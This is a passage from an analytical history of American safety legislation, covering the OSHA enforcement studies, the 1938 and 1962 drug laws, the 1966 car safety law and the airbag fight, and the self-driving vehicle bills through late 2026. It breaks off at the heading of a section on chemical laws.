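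In 1970 Congress put most workplaces under federal safety rules, and economists later used enforcement data to study who benefited. Bartel and Thomas argued in *Predation through Regulation* (1985) that such rules favor firms that can comply more cheaply than their rivals. A large firm can spread the cost of a safety engineer over more output, and a unionized firm may already meet the standard because its union demanded it. If the burden on rivals is heavy enough, prices rise and the favored firm gains more from the increase than it spends on complying.

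They studied American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, using fines for safety violations and spending on pollution control as measures of regulation. They estimated how the effect on average pay depended on three features of an industry, namely the average number of workers per plant (*S*), the percentage of workers under union contracts (*U*), and the percentage of jobs in the Northeast and Midwest (*F*):

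*effect on pay = −12.39 + 0.0345 S + 0.0917 U + 0.1526 F*

The effect is strongly negative for an industry of small, nonunion plants in the South or West. It is about +2 for an industry with the average values of 111 workers per plant, 44 percent unionization and 43 percent of jobs in the Northeast and Midwest. With plant size and unionization at their averages, the effect is −4.5 if none of the jobs are in the Northeast and Midwest and +9.9 if 94 percent are, the highest share in the data. Moving from 0 to 94 percent raised pay by about 5 percent.

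The results for profits were different. Regulation still slightly reduced profits in the average industry, but with the other features at their averages, the effect turned positive once about 54 percent of workers were under union contracts or about 58 percent of jobs were in the Northeast and Midwest. Bartel and Thomas think their profit data are poor and trust the pay results more. If the pay results are right, workers in large, unionized northern plants benefited most clearly, and we would expect unions to defend these rules more reliably than employers did.

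The evidence does not establish the deliberate attack on competitors that their title implies. The data describe whole industries, so the transfer from small firms to large ones is an inference. The data also all date from after the law passed, so they show who had reason to defend the rules but not who had lobbied for the law. The rules also did some good. In an earlier paper, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (1982), Bartel and Thomas estimated that a 10 percent increase in inspections reduced the rate of lost workdays by about 0.4 percent.

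## The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Roll-call analysis is little help with the 1938 drug law, because Congress settled most of its clauses in committee and the Senate passed a 1935 version without a recorded vote. Historians instead use drafts, hearings and letters to trace what changed between the versions that failed and the one that passed. Such a case history can show a mechanism, such as how a disaster leads to a new clause in a statute, but not how often the mechanism works, since it leaves out the disasters that did not change the law.

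The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 suits the method because Congress considered five main versions of it in five years, with the same sponsor and mostly the same opponents. David Cavers gave the fullest account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, published within months of the signing. Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft the first version, and he warned readers that this made him a biased judge.

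### Five bills in five years

The proposal to replace the 1906 law came from inside the government. Early in 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, about residues of the insecticide lead arsenate on fruit. According to the historian Suzanne Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, Campbell went on to the law's other faults and left with permission to draft a replacement. Cavers gives Tugwell more of the credit. Tugwell knew the writers of the popular books then attacking consumer products, and in Cavers's account he was the one who asked Campbell whether the law was adequate.

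Most of the drafters were FDA officials and Agriculture Department lawyers. They wanted to regulate cosmetics and medical devices, ban false advertising as well as false labels, and give food standards the force of law. They left out any general licensing system, which would have required companies to get permission before selling. Cavers thought Congress would have rejected one and doubted that the science was ready for it. The chairmen of both agriculture committees declined to take the bill. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor and former city health commissioner, introduced it in June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

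The affected industries sold about $10 billion of goods a year. Every member of the House had food processors, druggists or newspapers in their district, so supporters could not build a majority from regions the bill did not affect. Drug makers protested most. They accused the drafters of plotting to end "self-medication", and one magazine writer suggested that people might need a prescription for aspirin. Publishers objected to a clause that would have let the government grade the quality of food, because grades would make brand advertising less valuable. Copeland dropped the clause in 1934, and a committee representing 150 leading magazines then said it was satisfied with the parts of the bill that concerned it.

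Newspapers mostly ignored the bill. *The New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blamed the newspapers' fear of losing advertising and President Franklin Roosevelt, who approved of the bill but gave it little of his time.

The FDA could not lawfully spend public money to influence Congress, but it could display products that the existing law allowed. Its exhibit included Banbar, a weed extract sold as a cure for diabetes, Radithor, a tonic containing radium, and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. A reporter named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors". The historian Clare Gordon's *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation* (2015) describes the exhibit's tour, which included the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago. The FDA also hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter,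 who wrote a book about the products and took the case to women's organizations.

Those organizations became the law's most active public supporters. As Olson would have expected, most of their members had joined for other reasons. The organizations disliked many of the compromises but worked harder after each one. In 1937 fourteen national women's organizations wrote a joint criticism of the version of the bill the Senate had just passed, and Copeland placed it in the official record.

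Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, thought the first bill too weak and called the second "emasculated". Arthur Kallet, speaking for the group, demanded that Copeland step down as chairman of the hearings because he gave health talks on a radio program that advertised yeast. The charge had some basis, but it made senators less willing to listen to Kallet's analysis of the bill. Many liberals accepted the group's verdict and gave up on the bill early, so they did little to resist the much more damaging amendments that came later.

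One of those amendments would limit the FDA to one seizure of a suspect product in most cases. The agency could seize a product in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend itself in distant courts. The Proprietary Association, the lobby for patent-medicine makers, wanted the limit. Senators Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home to Vick Chemical, and Bennett Clark of Missouri, home to the maker of Listerine, led the effort. The Senate adopted the amendment in 1935 by 44 votes to 29.

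A dispute between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FDA did even more harm. The FTC already policed advertising and did not want to share the work. By June 1936 each chamber had passed a version of the bill, and control of advertising was the main unresolved issue. Sam Rayburn, the House majority leader, complained that members of the FTC had lobbied harder than anyone he had seen in his 23 years in Congress. The House rejected a compromise by 190 to 70, and the bill died.

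By then some leading food and drug advertisers preferred the FDA, because they thought only that agency could control their disreputable competitors. They were the nearest thing in this history to Yandle's bootleggers, and they lost. Apart from them, Cavers thought, the better firms feared the burden of strict rules more than they expected to benefit. But the industry held back from killing the bill outright. Its sales depended on goodwill built through years of advertising, and publicly defeating a safety law might have convinced customers that it had something to hide.

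### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a close relative of antifreeze, and checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Animal tests or a search of the published literature would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. Just over 100 people died. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children, though later accounts often describe the victims as mostly children.

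Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could act only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it did not. Almost all of the agency's field staff searched for the 240 gallons the company had made, and they recovered all but about six. The company paid a $26,000 fine.

None of the bills before Congress would have required a safety test before sale. Cavers, who had reason to defend his own draft, conceded that the disaster could have happened even if one of these bills had been law. Copeland then introduced a separate bill that barred any drug "not generally recognized as safe" until the government had cleared it, and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee inserted into the main bill.

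Under the enacted clause, a company had to submit its safety reports, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. If the government did nothing, the company could start selling after 60 days. Officials could extend this to 180 days, and they could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate. Although the default favored the company, this pre-market review was a large change. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, notes that very few agencies can block a product before it reaches the market, and that this veto gives a small agency much more influence than the power to punish violations afterwards.

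### Did the deaths produce the law?

The usual account is that public outrage forced Congress to act. According to the FDA's official history, the outcry changed the drug provisions and got the whole bill passed. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) treats this "tragedy narrative" as an example of a story scholars tell about almost every safety law, and as a rival to capture theory.

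Carpenter gives the leading role to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who determined how the deaths were understood. According to a review of his book in the magazine Asterisk, newspapers at first gave the poisonings little coverage, and most of the victims were Black men, whose deaths the press tended to ignore. Sympathy grew after a Department of Agriculture report drew attention to the death of a white girl. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the same book, adds that Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, used photographs of the girl and called for the licensing of new drugs. In this account, the deaths created an opportunity for regulation, but using it required an agency that already had a remedy to propose.

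Birkland's pattern, in which a disaster frees a stuck bill, fits the 1938 law poorly. Before the deaths, the Senate had already passed versions in 1935 and 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. The 1936 version failed because the two chambers disagreed over whether the FDA or the FTC should regulate advertising. The FTC's supporters had also begun, before the deaths, to advance a separate bill that gave the FTC that power. Congress approved it in March 1938, which removed the main obstacle to agreement between the chambers.

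The deaths did not frighten every opponent. Apple growers wanted to be able to challenge limits on insecticide residues in any federal district court, and in the spring of 1938 they persuaded a House committee to agree. Wallace wrote that the old law would be better than a new one with this provision. The House passed the bill anyway on June 1, more than seven months after the poisonings, and most of the damage was removed only in a conference between the two chambers. The growers evidently still thought jurisdiction mattered, although Gordon describes the earlier disputes as largely matters of wording and jurisdiction that came to seem trivial after the tragedy.

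There is also little sign of the outcry. Five months after the law passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

The evidence supports the simple story that the deaths of 1937 led to the new-drug clause. Asterisk reports that the FDA had already wanted the power to approve drugs, but its own 1933 draft did not include it. After the deaths, the clause passed with hardly any opposition. Whether the deaths also helped to pass the rest of the bill is less clear. Junod doubts that the bill would have become law without the public's support, and thinks the horror of the deaths pushed it through. Cavers thought that some law was nearly always certain and that the real fight was over how strong it would be. His view fits the sequence of votes better, although he was defending work he had taken part in.

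### A bill about prices

The next major drug law began as an attack on monopoly. In 1956 the FTC began investigating antibiotic prices, and two years later it accused five firms of keeping the price of one antibiotic, tetracycline, artificially rigid. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who led the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959. *Allied Against Reform*, Dominique Tobbell's study of the drug industry's political alliances, lists labor leaders, consumer groups and disease-based organizations among the reformers and describes the cost of medicines as their main concern.

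Kefauver's bill, introduced in 1961, would have made companies license a new drug to competitors after three years in return for a royalty. It would also have required proof that a drug worked and the use of generic names. The FDA helped draft the parts that concerned its own powers.

The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the drug makers' lobby, looked to doctors for help. Many doctors resented the amount of drug advertising, and the industry suspected them of blaming drug prices to distract attention from their own fees. But the industry and the American Medical Association both feared government control over medicine. Drug companies told doctors that an attack on drug costs was an attack on all private medicine, and that a stronger FDA would decide what doctors could prescribe. The companies also had older ties to medical schools, which relied on them for research grants and fellowships.

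The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Kefauver did not have a majority. The committee removed the provision for licensing patents. In June 1962, officials of the Kennedy administration and aides to the committee's leaders met industry lawyers without telling Kefauver and agreed on a text that weakened much of what remained. He denounced the agreement on the Senate floor. Tobbell describes the bill at this stage as all but dead.

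### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide was a sedative that European companies also promoted for morning sickness. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from developing, and it did this to thousands of babies. The German doctor Widukind Lenz linked the drug to these birth defects in November 1961. In January 1962 the American heart specialist Helen Taussig heard about the cases from one of her students and went to Europe to investigate, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts.

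An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence inadequate and worried about reports of nerve damage in users. The 1938 law gave her 60 days to act, so she kept finding the application incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the company resubmitted it. Meanwhile, the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, because the law allowed almost unlimited distribution of a drug labeled as experimental.

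On July 15, 1962, *The Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article calling Kelsey the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Carpenter established that Kefauver's staff had given Mintz the story. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. The Judiciary Committee took the bill up again and restored many of the safety provisions. The Senate passed it 78 to 0 on August 23, and the House passed its version 347 to 0 in September. In October, Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, named for Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas.

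The order of events supports Carpenter more clearly in 1962 than in 1938. When the June meeting weakened the bill, European doctors had known the cause of the birth defects for seven months, and some American specialists had known for nearly as long. The change in July was that voters learned of the harm from a newspaper story with an American official as its hero, while Congress already had a bill that angry voters could support. The leak would have had no effect without a real disaster to report, and many senators' aides leak stories to no effect.

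The unanimous votes overstate how far the industry changed its position. Drug makers stopped resisting new safety powers once opposing them had become dangerous, but they had already won on prices. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the final version had lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. Thalidomide had nothing to do with price, so it did not help Kefauver save the pricing measures he had started with. Unions and consumer groups, which had mainly wanted cheaper medicines, got a law about testing.

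The 1962 law required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It passed because it was already in a bill that had become hard to oppose. Under the 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected, but the 1962 law required the agency's approval first. It also gave the FDA control over drug tests on people.

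The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market, because few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the birth defects. This is a fair point about the animal tests of the time. It is a weaker objection to the amendments' limits on experimental distribution, because most of the Americans who took the drug had received it that way.

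### Peltzman's criticism and the replies

The best-known attack on the 1962 law's results is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted about forty a year, but companies introduced about sixteen a year after 1962.

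Peltzman then looked for a benefit to offset this loss. If the law had screened out useless drugs, doctors should have kept prescribing the drugs introduced after it as they gained experience with them, and dropped more of the older ones. He found little difference and concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective new drugs before 1962. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

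One reply was that the number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s, before the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. They found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about threefold in Britain during the 1960s and about sixfold in the United States. Part of the American fall therefore had causes outside American law, but the law probably caused a substantial part of it. FDA officials also argued that Peltzman's count gave a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady.

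Peltzman's estimate of the benefit looks weaker. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, so experience had not weeded them out as Peltzman's test assumed. A 1977 article in *Regulation*, a magazine now published by the Cato Institute, observed that manufacturers made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America, where they did not have to meet FDA standards.

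The stronger half of the criticism is that new drugs arrived more slowly, but for many years it had no political effect. David Vogel (1989) remarks in *AIDS and the politics of drug lag* that the law's critics had had almost no influence until shortly before he wrote. Patients who die for lack of a drug that nobody has developed do not know it, and neither do their families. The critics gained influence in the 1980s, when people with AIDS knew of specific drugs they could not get and organized to demand them.

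### The five questions answered

| | 1938 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who proposed it?** | FDA officials, with Tugwell's support | Kefauver, as a law on prices; the FDA helped with the safety provisions |
| **Who supplied the majority?** | Members of both parties who already accepted that some law would pass; women's organizations were the main outside support | Every member who voted, once the Kelsey story was out |
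| **Who had blocked it, and why did they give way?** | Patent-medicine makers, publishers, apple growers and the FTC; most gave way after winning concessions | Drug makers, with the American Medical Association as an ally; they had already won on prices, and publicity made it dangerous to oppose safety powers |
| **Who shaped the text?** | FDA officials and congressional lawyers, with amendments from trade associations | Kefauver's staff, the FDA, the Kennedy administration and industry lawyers |
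| **What did supporters concede?** | FDA control of advertising, quality grades for food, full disclosure of drug formulas, and some power to seize products | Compulsory licensing of patents and most other measures to lower prices |

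## Car safety laws in the United States since 1966

The federal car safety law of 1966, like the drug law of 1962, passed without a recorded vote against it and soon after a newspaper scandal. In March 1966, people were shocked to learn that General Motors (GM) had hired detectives to investigate one of its critics. No disaster preceded the law, however. Cars killed 49,000 Americans in 1965, but a few at a time, and Birkland's theory of focusing events would not lead us to expect that kind of harm to move Congress.

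### From the first hearing to the signing

Before 1966, the federal government regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states. More than half of the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*. Carmakers blamed accidents on drivers and roads. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but the cars sold poorly. Weingroff (2021), in the Federal Highway Administration history *A Moment in Time*, recounts that the industry then dropped safety from its sales pitches. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama began holding hearings on car design in 1956, but by 1964 he had won little more than a law on safety equipment in cars the government bought.

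Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a former governor of Connecticut, opened his own hearings on March 22, 1965. His subcommittee dealt with the organization of the government, so it could investigate car safety but could not send a bill on it to the floor. Over the next year it held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, advised it without pay while he finished a book.

*Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, criticized the handling of GM's Chevrolet Corvair, but Nader's main argument applied to every car. He told the subcommittee that people will always make mistakes at the wheel, so engineers should build cars that protect them when they do. This engineering argument was also politically useful because it moved the blame from millions of drivers, who voted, to a handful of companies.

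Nader testified on February 10, 1966. The next day two men followed him into a Senate office building, and a police officer asked them to leave. When the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

On March 2 President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his own proposals, and the chairmen of the two commerce committees introduced them the same day. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress says Ribicoff objected to the bill because it gave the government only "discretionary" authority to set safety standards. The Levin Center says the bill would not have required new features before the 1970 models. Ribicoff asked whether Congress meant to watch 50 million cars leave the assembly lines without any safety rules.

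GM admitted a week later that it had ordered an investigation. It called the investigation routine and said it had wanted to know whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. But the detectives had asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. GM's president, James Roche, apologized at a televised hearing on March 22, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

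The Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the administration's bill to require interim standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 21, and the Senate passed it 76 to 0 three days later. The House committee went further by adding trucks and buses and calling for standards for used cars. Morton Mintz of *The Washington Post*, whose story about Frances Kelsey had revived the drug bill four years earlier, covered the House committee's work and described the hearings as arduous in *House Unit Approves Expanded Safety Bill* (1966).

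The House vote on August 17 was 371 to 0 according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, and 317 to 0 according to Weingroff. The larger number is probably right, because Voteview shows 366 members voting on another bill the day before, and Weingroff also reports 317 yes votes for a companion highway bill on August 18. The House approved the final text 365 to 0 on August 31, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9. According to the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing* (1966), he told the guests that there was "nothing new or radical" in the law, because Washington had regulated food safety since 1906.

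Congress would probably have passed some car safety law in 1966 even without the scandal. Ribicoff had been holding hearings for almost a year, and the administration had already offered a bill, before GM admitted anything. The scandal does more to explain the law's strength, because the committee made the standards mandatory only afterward. *Automotive News* ran a headline complaining that the law had stripped the industry of its freedom. The carmakers did win two points. The Senate voted 62 to 14 against criminal penalties, and once a federal standard was in force, no state could apply a different one to the same feature of a car.

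### A coalition with almost no organization

The consumer side had one famous witness, Nader, and sympathetic reporters, but hardly any organization. He had no staff and no members. The Center for Auto Safety and Nader's Public Citizen, which later lobbied on car safety, were not founded until 1970 and 1971. In 1970 GM settled Nader's lawsuit over its investigation of him for $425,000, and he pledged to spend whatever remained after expenses on monitoring the company.

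Much of the expertise came from people who worked for the government. Daniel Patrick Moynihan had written about car design in 1959 and, as an assistant secretary of labor, hired Nader as a $50-a-day consultant in 1964. Nader praised a small group of researchers at the Bureau of Public Roads, who had found that most accidents involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

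Doctors were a second group of experts. William Haddon, a physician who studied accidents as a public health problem, became the first head of the new safety agency. In 1965 a New Jersey pediatrician, Seymour Charles, founded Physicians for Automotive Safety, whose members picketed that year's New York auto show.

Trial lawyers contributed mainly through their cases. Nader's chapter on the Corvair drew on lawsuits by injured people, so GM suspected him of working for the plaintiffs. The lawyers also had an interest in the law's wording, and the enacted law allows courts to hold a company liable even if it meets the federal standards.

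Unions do not appear in Weingroff's or the Levin Center's account of the hearings, although the United Auto Workers represented the people who built the cars. Any support unions gave was probably not decisive. Insurers were closer to opponents. Nader accused them of helping carmakers finance safety groups that lectured drivers, and of knowing about dangerous designs for years while quietly accepting compensation from manufacturers for some claims.

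This small coalition won unanimously, partly because members of Congress risked little by voting yes. The law told the government to write design standards but contained none itself, so nobody yet knew what a car that met them would cost. The four big carmakers also had less reach in Congress than the food and drug companies of the 1930s, which had druggists and newspapers in every district. The carmakers' trade association was based in Detroit, and they had little practice at fighting federal rules because they had never faced any important ones. Members had also lost patience with voluntary action. According to an encyclopedia entry, *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, they noted that safety door latches had taken ten years to become standard after engineers showed that they worked.

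Some opposition did not show up in the vote. In *Do We Need A Federal Auto Safety Law?* (Staggers and Cunningham, 1966), a magazine debate published in August, the chairman of the House committee argued for the bill and Glenn Cunningham, a Republican on the committee, argued against it. No one voted no that month. As in 1962, opposing a safety bill in public had become dangerous.

### The fight over airbags

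The carmakers regained influence once the argument moved from a general power to regulate to rules for particular devices. Their longest fight was over passive restraints, such as airbags and belts that close automatically with the door, which protect people without their having to do anything. The issue mattered because only about one driver in nine wore a seat belt around 1980.

| Year | Decision on passive restraints |
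|---|---|
| 1969 | The Transportation Department proposes to require them |
| 1972 | It sets a deadline of 1975 for front seats; until then, carmakers may instead fit an interlock that stops a car from starting while belts are unfastened |
| 1974 | Congress forbids the department to require interlocks and reserves a power to veto any passive-restraint rule |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement and proposes a trial program |
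| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration repeals it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the repeal unlawful |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores it, with a way out if enough states require people to wear belts |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags |

The carmakers had more influence over most of these decisions than they had over votes in Congress. In April 1971 Ford's leaders, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, complained to President Nixon about safety rules in a meeting recorded by the White House taping system. Later that year the department allowed the interlock as an alternative, and most companies chose it. Drivers hated it, and for once voters were angry at the regulators. Congress sided with the drivers.

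The weak economy also helped the industry politically. Detroit's carmakers lost billions of dollars in 1980, and Chrysler survived on federal loan guarantees. The Reagan administration presented its review of the passive-restraint rule as part of a package to help the carmakers. By then the press had long stopped following car safety closely.

Insurers changed sides during these years. In 1969 Haddon left the government to run the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers had founded ten years earlier, and turned it into a research center on crashes and car design. Allstate, a large insurer, campaigned publicly for airbags in the 1970s.

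Medical costs were rising fast in the 1970s, and many states limited how quickly insurers could raise their rates, so insurers probably gained from any device that cut claims sooner than it cut premiums. In the long run, however, premiums follow claims, so a country with fewer injuries needs less insurance. In workers' compensation, by contrast, insurers had supported a law that gave them new customers.

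The 1966 law allowed anyone adversely affected by a safety standard to ask a federal appeals court to review it. When the administration repealed the passive-restraint rule in October 1981, State Farm, the largest car insurer, and a trade association of insurers sued. The agency argued that carmakers now planned to meet the rule with automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars. Since drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off, the agency doubted that the rule would save enough lives to justify its cost of about $1 billion.

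The Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily when it abandoned its rule, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since its own studies showed that belt use more than doubled in cars that had them. Justice White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost. The Court held that an agency must justify abandoning a rule as well as it must justify adopting one.

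The Court sent the question back to the department without ordering anyone to install airbags. In 1984 Dole offered a bargain. Carmakers would phase in passive restraints from the 1987 models, but the rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. The carmakers paid for a national campaign for such laws. Most states passed one, and more people wore belts, but many of the laws were too weak to meet Dole's conditions, so the rule stood.

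Before Congress required airbags, some companies had found that they helped sell cars. Iacocca, who now ran Chrysler, made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars and advertised them. In December 1991, Congress passed a highway funding law that required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. The fight had lasted 22 years, and by its end existing rules and the market had already led carmakers to start installing airbags, so the law mostly required them to finish.

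Insurers and consumer groups made their alliance permanent in 1989, when they founded Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. Insurance companies help fund it and share its board with consumer and safety groups. A year earlier, the two sides had fought each other in California, where Nader campaigned for a ballot measure to cut insurance rates and insurers spent tens of millions of dollars opposing it. The alliance has lasted because it covers only the issues they agree on.

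The coalition resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, but the insurers contributed more than money. They had staff who followed the subject after reporters lost interest, their own crash data, and the means to litigate for years. Their support was not enough by itself, since Coleman suspended the rule in 1976 despite Allstate's campaign, but it became decisive when a court was willing to hear them.

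Airbags have saved many lives, though fewer than their supporters promised. In 1977 the government expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017 and about 50,000 over three decades. The shortfall is partly because many more people now wear seat belts. Early airbags also killed about 290 people, many of them children, so Congress ordered a safer design in 1998.

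### The self-driving car bills of 2017 and 2018

In 2017 it was the industry that wanted a law. Federal standards were written for cars with human drivers, so manufacturers could not legally sell a car without a steering wheel unless the government granted an exemption, and each manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September. The bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000 and barred states from regulating the design or performance of self-driving cars. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later.

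The alliance behind the airbag now joined a coalition to block the bills. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed them, and *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an R Street Institute essay by two supporters of the legislation, also lists unions, trial lawyers and insurers among the critics. The groups wanted different things. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had already persuaded both committees to leave heavy trucks out of the bills. Trial lawyers wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration.

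A few Democratic senators were able to block the self-driving car bill because the Senate's leaders were unwilling to spend days of floor time on it, so it could pass only by general agreement. The critics' case grew stronger in March 2018, when a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In December, supporters tried to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation but failed.

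The main dispute over the 2017 bills was pre-emption. The 1966 law displaced a state rule only when a federal standard on the same point was in force, and it set a date for the first standards. The 2017 bills would have displaced state rules at once and left the federal standards for later. Safety groups had good reason to fear this, though they could accept the 1966 arrangement.

Each side says the other has cost lives. The R Street essay counts more than 278,000 traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024 and argues that earlier deployment would have prevented many of them, though it gives no estimate. Carney's *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) blames an industry that profits when people get hurt in crashes. The safety argument has become stronger as the cars have improved, but it is a weak criticism of the 2018 decision, because the exemptions mattered only for vehicles that did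 not meet existing standards. Any company could already run self-driving cars with ordinary controls where a state allowed it, and at the end of 2018 none had more than several hundred on the road.

Opponents of the bills can point to October 2023, when California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a GM subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Lawyers could argue over whether the 2017 text would have prevented the suspension. But by stopping the bills, safety groups also gave up a requirement, included in both, that companies report to the government on how they made their cars safe. Congress has passed nothing in place of the bills.

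### Where federal legislation stands in late 2026

A new SELF DRIVE Act has split Congress along party lines. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026. The Legis1 report *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes Democratic objections to overriding the states. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group including Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had pushed for the bill against union resistance.

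Self-driving trucks, which the Teamsters had kept out of the earlier bills, got further. On May 22 the House Transportation Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill that included the first federal framework for self-driving trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework, though only the committee had passed it, not the full House as the title suggests. Manufacturers would have to show through a documented "safety case" that a truck drives at least as safely as a person. A human would have to ride along with hazardous cargo or schoolchildren, and remote drivers would have to work in the United States. Labor would have seats on the committee that recommends further rules, and drivers and mechanics would get training grants.

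Those concessions probably made the truck plan easier for labor's allies to accept. The lopsided vote is still weak evidence of agreement about self-driving trucks, because the same bill funded roads and transit in every member's district. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles car design, had approved its own vehicle safety bill 48 to 1 the day before (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026), but that bill left out major provisions on self-driving cars.

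The transportation bill then stalled. In July its sponsor, Sam Graves, postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress extended the existing programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, notes that the full House had still not debated the bill by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress.

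Without a statute, the executive branch is making policy on its own. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the administration is drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road. The safety agency granted Amazon's Zoox an exemption for its robotaxis in the summer of 2026 and, as Bode reports, opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab in Austin. Local coalitions have stopped at least one bill. In November, a Washington, D.C., council committee put off a vote on allowing driverless cars after activists and members raised concerns about job losses and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

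Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the Transportation Committee, wants to start the next negotiations from the BUILD America text, including its rules for trucks. Davis, however, expects as many as a third of the committee's seats to change hands.

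## American chemical laws from 1970 to 2016

Unions had almost no part in the car safety law of 1966. Four years later they won the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which gave the federal government power over safety in nearly every private workplace. They then helped pass the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the first general federal law on industrial chemicals. Congress rewrote that law in 2016, this time with support from the chemical industry, which got a limit on what states could do in return.

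### Labor's workplace law

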